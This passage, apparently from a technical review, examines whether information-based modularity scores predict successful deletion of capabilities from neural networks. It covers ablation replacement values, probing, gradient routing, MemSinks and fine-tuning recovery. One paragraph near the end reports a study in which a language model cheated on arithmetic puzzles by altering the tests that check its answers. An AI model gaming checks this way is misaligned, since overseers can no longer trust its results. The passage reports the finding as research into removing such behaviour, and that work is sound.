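Another possible explanation is that the units that detect a concept in the input are not those that control it in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sorts units into these two roles. Mueller and colleagues cite its finding that the two groups hardly overlap, so they repeated their experiment with units chosen for their estimated effect on the output. Changing these units generally had much larger effects on the intended concepts but was slightly less selective. Choosing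 units by their influence can help find those that matter to a capability, but it doesn't ensure that changing them will leave other capabilities intact.

### Whether a capability is a factor at all

Tense is a factor because every sentence has a tense. A capability, such as adding numbers or writing working code, is something a network can do across many inputs. It has no value for a single example until someone defines one, and the obvious definitions can pick out different units from one another.

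One option is to label each input by whether it calls for the capability. If half the prompts ask for a sum, a unit that is active on exactly those prompts has 1 bit of information about the label and can have a perfect modularity score. But it may only detect that the prompt is about arithmetic. Other units could do the adding, and the network might still add correctly if this unit were removed.

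Another option is to label each example by whether the network succeeds. This label is closer to the capability, but success also depends on difficulty, so a unit that tracks the length of the numbers could score well. If the network always succeeds, the label's entropy is 0, and scores that divide by the entropy are undefined.

A third option is to label a quantity that the task requires, such as whether two digits add up to ten or more and so produce a carry. If all pairs of digits are equally common, 45 percent of them produce a carry, and the label has 0.99 bits of entropy. However, the two digits determine the carry completely, so CInfoM is undefined for it if the digits are also on the list. The label is also useful only if the network computes a carry, and it could use another method.

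Researchers can avoid these choices by defining the capability as performance on a set of tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, for instance, looks for the attention heads whose removal lowers that performance. This definition directly meets the requirements for removal, but it does not provide the per-example values that every modularity score needs.

### Using scores to find candidates

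A defender of the scores could reply that they were meant only to suggest which units to test, not to prove removability. Running the data once through a layer of 4,096 units gives all the activities needed for the information matrix. Deleting each unit in turn takes 4,096 more runs, and deleting every pair takes about 8.4 million. Even an imperfect ranking could make most of those runs unnecessary, and the results on class selectivity suggest that a ranking can be informative when the damage is measured on the right task.

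This is a good reason to compute scores, but the ranking has to allow for correlation. In the two-factor example, a copy of B has 0.531 bits of information about A, while a noisy copy of A that is wrong one time in five has only 0.278 bits. Ranking by plain mutual information would therefore put the copy of B first. Conditioning on B corrects the order, because the copy of B then has 0 bits of information about A and the noisy copy of A has 0.105.

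Combining the score with a measure of whether the network uses the unit also helps, and some such measures take little compute. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted how much removing it damaged both overall accuracy and accuracy on single classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that incoming weights indicate importance. Outgoing weights are the ones to check for a unit that later layers don't use. Gradients estimate how much a small change in each unit would alter the output. They account for everything downstream and need only one backward pass per example.

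Ranking a unit too low is a worse error than ranking it too high, because it can leave the capability in place rather than just waste one test. N and A XOR N would both be at the bottom of any ranking based on single units, and checking weights and gradients would also miss them if no later part of the network uses them yet. Retraining could still put them to use. Removal therefore requires deleting the candidates together and including the units that the ranking left out when searching for what survives.

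## Testing removal by deleting the units

The most direct way to find out whether units hold a capability is to delete them and see what the network can still do. A test that covers all three requirements for removal takes six steps:

1. Choose the units in advance, using examples that play no part in the later steps.
2. Decide what replaces their activity: zero, their average activity, or their activity on another example picked at random.
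3. Measure how much of the target capability the network loses, and how much of everything else.
4. Delete many random sets of the same size and compare the damage.
5. Train probes on the remaining units to see what they still reveal about the capability.
6. Fine-tune the network briefly on examples of the capability, and compare its recovery with that of a network that never learned it.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) searches language models for sets of components that are necessary, sufficient and specific for one fact in one task. Necessity and specificity correspond to the two measurements in step 3. Removal doesn't require sufficiency, because a capability can also depend on general components that the network should keep.

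### Choosing a replacement value

Choosing a replacement means assuming something about how the rest of the network treats it. The last column of this table applies each replacement to the two-factor example, where one unit copies A, another copies B, and A and B agree nine times in ten.

| Replacement | Assumption | Effect on the copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| zero | later units treat zero as neutral | every example looks like A = 0 |
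| average | later units treat the average as missing information | activity is always 0.5, which never occurs normally |
| value from another example | activities need to be realistic only one at a time | the two units differ in half the examples instead of a tenth |

Deleting a unit literally means setting it to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the network. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal itself. Also, if most test examples happen to have A = 0, setting the copy of A to zero hardly lowers accuracy, even though the network can no longer tell the two values of A apart.

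Replacing a unit's activity with its average gives later units the best general guess at the missing value. Resampling keeps each activity within its normal range but breaks its relation to the other units' activities. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that gives the network the lowest loss, to minimize the damage that comes from a misleading replacement.

The choice of replacement value affects the results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut language models down to the components needed for one task, and had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. A careful test therefore uses at least two replacement values. Zero should take priority when the units will actually be removed, particularly if they were switched off for part of the network's training.

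### Measuring the damage

For language models, researchers usually measure a capability by the loss on relevant text. After a deletion, this loss can be misleadingly high because the network gives a tiny probability to a few words typical of that text, even if it retains much of its knowledge of the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* corrects for this by fitting an adjustment to each word's overall probability before measuring the loss.

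The random sets in step 4 should come from the same layers as the chosen units and have similar average activity, since deleting nearly silent units harms nothing. If the chosen set damages the capability more than any of 99 random sets does, the probability of that result by chance is 1 in 100. The same comparison is needed for the other capabilities, because a set that damages everything would pass a test of the target capability alone.

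Some researchers fine-tune the network on other data after the deletion to repair general damage. This is a reasonable part of a removal method, but they should report the losses before and after the repair. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the units were separate from the rest of the network or the rest adapted to their deletion during fine-tuning.

### What correlation does to the test

Deleting unit 1, the copy of A, lowers overall accuracy on A only from 100 to 90 percent, because the network can still predict A from B. In cases where A and B differ, accuracy falls from 100 percent to 0.

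The overall figure makes a successful removal look like a failure. Removing the 0.531 bits that unit 2 carries about A would also damage B, so accuracy after a clean removal should be compared with the accuracy that B alone allows, not with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Scoring the disagreeing cases separately shows the loss, but it can still miss a surviving copy of A. Suppose a third unit is a noisy copy that is wrong one time in five. When this unit and unit 2 conflict, unit 2 predicts A more reliably, so a good probe trained on the original data ignores the noisy copy. The probe does much better if all four combinations are weighted equally in its training and test data, because B then gives no information about A.

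| Units that remain | Accuracy on A | Where A and B differ | Accuracy with equal weights | Bits about A, B known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies of A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.469 |
| copy of B | 90% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| copy of B, noisy copy of A | 90% | 0% | 80% | 0.105 |

Only the last two columns distinguish a complete removal from a partial one. Training the probe only on cases where A and B disagree would be a mistake, because A is always the opposite of B in those cases and the probe could reach 100 percent accuracy from unit 2 alone. If A and B never disagree in the data, no probe can separate them.

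### Why researchers train networks for deletion

Finding the right units to delete in a trained network is difficult. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories and 100 others that were repeated 128 times. After the model memorized the repeated stories, they used two existing methods to find the units responsible and deleted them. One method removed the memorized stories only by damaging the model's general performance, and the other did less damage but removed less. Both worked better when the repeated text was a random string of words, probably because memorizing an ordinary story uses the same units as writing one.

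An alternative is to choose before training which units will hold the capability. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a general method for this. Each training example produces a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter. The method blocks or reweights parts of this gradient so that examples of the target capability mainly change the chosen units. The whole network still computes the output.

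In their main language experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of the fifth of the stories that mention trees or forests. They added 64 units to each of the first five layers and routed typical words from these stories to the added units. After training, they deleted those units and repaired the model with 64 other stories. They then retrained it on 64 forest stories to see how much of the knowledge came back.

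When every forest story had a label, a model trained without those stories (the filtered model) resisted retraining best. The routed model had poorer general performance, and after a correction for this it only matched RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on unwanted text. When some labels were missing, the routed model did better than both RMU and the filtered model, because the filtered model had learned from the unlabelled forest stories.

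Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to what they call absorption. Once the added units have learned from labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn.

As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with the same added units but no routing. Deleting those units had a negligible effect, so the routed model lost forest knowledge because of what routing had put in its added units. This control is better than relying only on random sets of units from the routed model, because it uses the same architecture and deletes the same units.

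### Probing what remains

Cloud and colleagues also trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 units, routing the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the units and 5 to 9 to the second. They then used a separate decoder to try to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone. The penalties mentioned below apply mainly to the units' total activity.

| Network | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
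|---|---|---|
| routed, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| not routed, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| not routed, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| trained only on 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the routed network, the decoder produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the half of the code it read held almost no information about them. But in the last row, a network that had never seen the digits 0 to 4 still encoded them well, because the strokes in one set of digits are useful for drawing the other. This matters for step 5, because a successful probe doesn't prove that a removal has failed. The researcher has to compare the result with the same probe on a network that never learned the capability.

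### General damage and co-adaptation

Removal must also leave other capabilities intact, and this was harder to achieve in a larger model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the units greatly raised the loss on ordinary web text as well as on virology text.

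They repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text, then retrained it on two virology examples. The loss on virology remained 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words only reduced the virology gap to 0.171, so the model had lost more than those words. Two examples are a very weak attempt at recovery, and the comparison with ordinary text can't show how a model that never learned virology would have responded.

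Ghosal and colleagues studied why such general damage occurs. They routed the repeated stories to one set of units and all other stories to another. Deleting the first set still raised the loss on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. The two sets learned from different stories but always produced the output together, so the second set had adjusted to the presence of the first, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation.

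A modularity score could miss the general units' dependence on the special units. Suppose the special units add 0.2 to some output on every input, and the general units learn to produce 0.2 too little. Setting the special units to zero then makes that output wrong on every input. But the special units' contribution is constant, so it has no mutual information with any factor. Mean ablation would also miss the problem, because it leaves the 0.2 in place.

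To prevent co-adaptation, Ghosal and colleagues proposed MemSinks, which keeps 70 percent of the units in the affected layers active for all stories. Each story also activates its own fixed selection from the remaining 30 percent. Because these selections differ between stories, the general units can't adjust to any one of them.

Deleting the whole pool then left the loss on new stories about the same as in ordinary training. On the repeated stories, the loss rose from nearly 0 to about two thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the deletion closed at least half the gap between repeated and new stories. MemSinks therefore protects other capabilities well but removes memorized text only partly. Ghosal and colleagues left its resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

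### Recovery under fine-tuning

*Beyond Data Filtering* tests recovery more demandingly. It trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles changed only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved parts were set to zero, so the model was also trained to work without them. This makes zero a sensible replacement value when deleting them.

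After deletion, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning, or about 92 million tokens of biology text, to match a model trained normally on everything. A model trained without biology articles needed 325 steps, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science articles needed 350. A model treated with RMU needed only 50. Setting the reserved parts to zero thus protected against relearning about as well as never training on the articles.

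Part of this resistance may come from the routed model being slightly weaker, since routing made training on general knowledge 5 to 6 percent less efficient. To check this, *Beyond Data Filtering* stopped training the filtered models when their general loss matched the routed model's, then fine-tuned them. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the routed model's recovery became equivalent to that of the model trained with only biology articles removed. This result supports comparing routing with filtering, but not claiming that routing works better.

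The paper also estimates how much knowledge ends up in the units that are not deleted. In a test meant to remove Spanish from a bilingual model, 20 percent of the Spanish training text, or 144 million tokens (words and word pieces), was unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount.

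Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several removable modules in one model. They express a model's performance as the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means the model performs as well as the ordinary model, and 0 means it performs like an untrained one.

A small model trained on children's stories scored 0.61 on one category after that category was removed, and a model that had never seen the category scored 0.65. Neither score was close to 0, because the other stories taught most of the language that the category needs. The 0.531 bits in the two-factor example are a similar case. The removal looks poor if the target is 0, but complete when compared with the model that never saw the category.

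Roland and colleagues also trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module matched the effect of training without the text on that subject, both immediately and after fine-tuning on 512 passages per subject. The same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method. When only half the training data had labels, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with routed modules and 0.85 with filtering.

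Roland and colleagues also trained a model on general text, froze it, and added a small adapter for each subject. With complete labels, removal worked about as well as with routing, because deleting the adapters restores a model that was never trained on the subjects. With half the labels missing, the adapters did as badly as filtering. Both routing and adapters continued to perform similarly to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one training run each.

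The amount of fine-tuning differs widely between these tests. The 512 passages contain about half a million words and word pieces, less than 1 percent of what the Wikipedia model needed for full recovery. A method can pass a short test and fail a longer one, so plotting recovery against the amount of fine-tuning is more informative than reporting a single result. The filtered model belongs on the same graph because it would also relearn with enough data.

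Later work applies the idea to other kinds of removal. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) redirects the influence of corrupted examples in an already trained network into added capacity, then removes that capacity. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets a behaviour. In that study, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles by changing the tests that check its answers. It cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts before the added units were deleted and almost never afterwards. A control with the same added units but no routing still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts after deletion.

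### An experiment to link scores and removal

Neither *Beyond Data Filtering* nor the papers by Cloud and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues, Roland and colleagues, and Ward and colleagues report an information-based modularity score, such as InfoM or CInfoM, alongside their main deletion results. *Beyond Data Filtering* does measure which parameters each example would change most, and finds that Spanish text would mainly change the units reserved for Spanish, but this doesn't measure what those units encode. We therefore can't yet tell from the deletion results whether a good modularity score predicts successful removal.

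A suitable experiment could combine two of the existing set-ups, using children's stories that differ in language and in whether they mention trees. Language is a convenient target because every story has a value for it, and the loss on Spanish text measures the capability itself. The experiment would have five steps:

1. Make the two factors independent in half the training runs, and let them agree nine times in ten in the other half, with all four combinations present.
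2. Route Spanish to reserved units, but let 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the Spanish batches also change the rest of the network. Train ten networks for each setting, or 100 in all.
3. Before deleting anything, compute CInfoM, MIG and UniBound on new stories, for the reserved units and for their whole layers.
4. Delete the reserved units and record the change in loss on Spanish and on English.
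5. Fine-tune on Spanish until each network matches an ordinary one, and compare the amount of text needed with that for networks trained only on English.

The analysis should compare networks with the same share of batches in step 2, because that share probably affects both the scores and the success of removal. Pooling all 100 networks could therefore produce a strong correlation even if the scores didn't help predict removal once the share was known. Within one group of ten networks, chance alone produces rank correlations of about 0.33 in either direction. Averaging over the ten groups reduces this to about 0.1, so the experiment could detect a moderate relationship but not a weak one.

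The reserved units might respond only to language at every setting, which would keep their CInfoM high, while the rest of the network learned more Spanish as the share of batches rose. Deletion would then remove less of the Spanish. In that case, a score for the reserved units alone would not predict removal, but UniBound for the whole layer would be more likely to.
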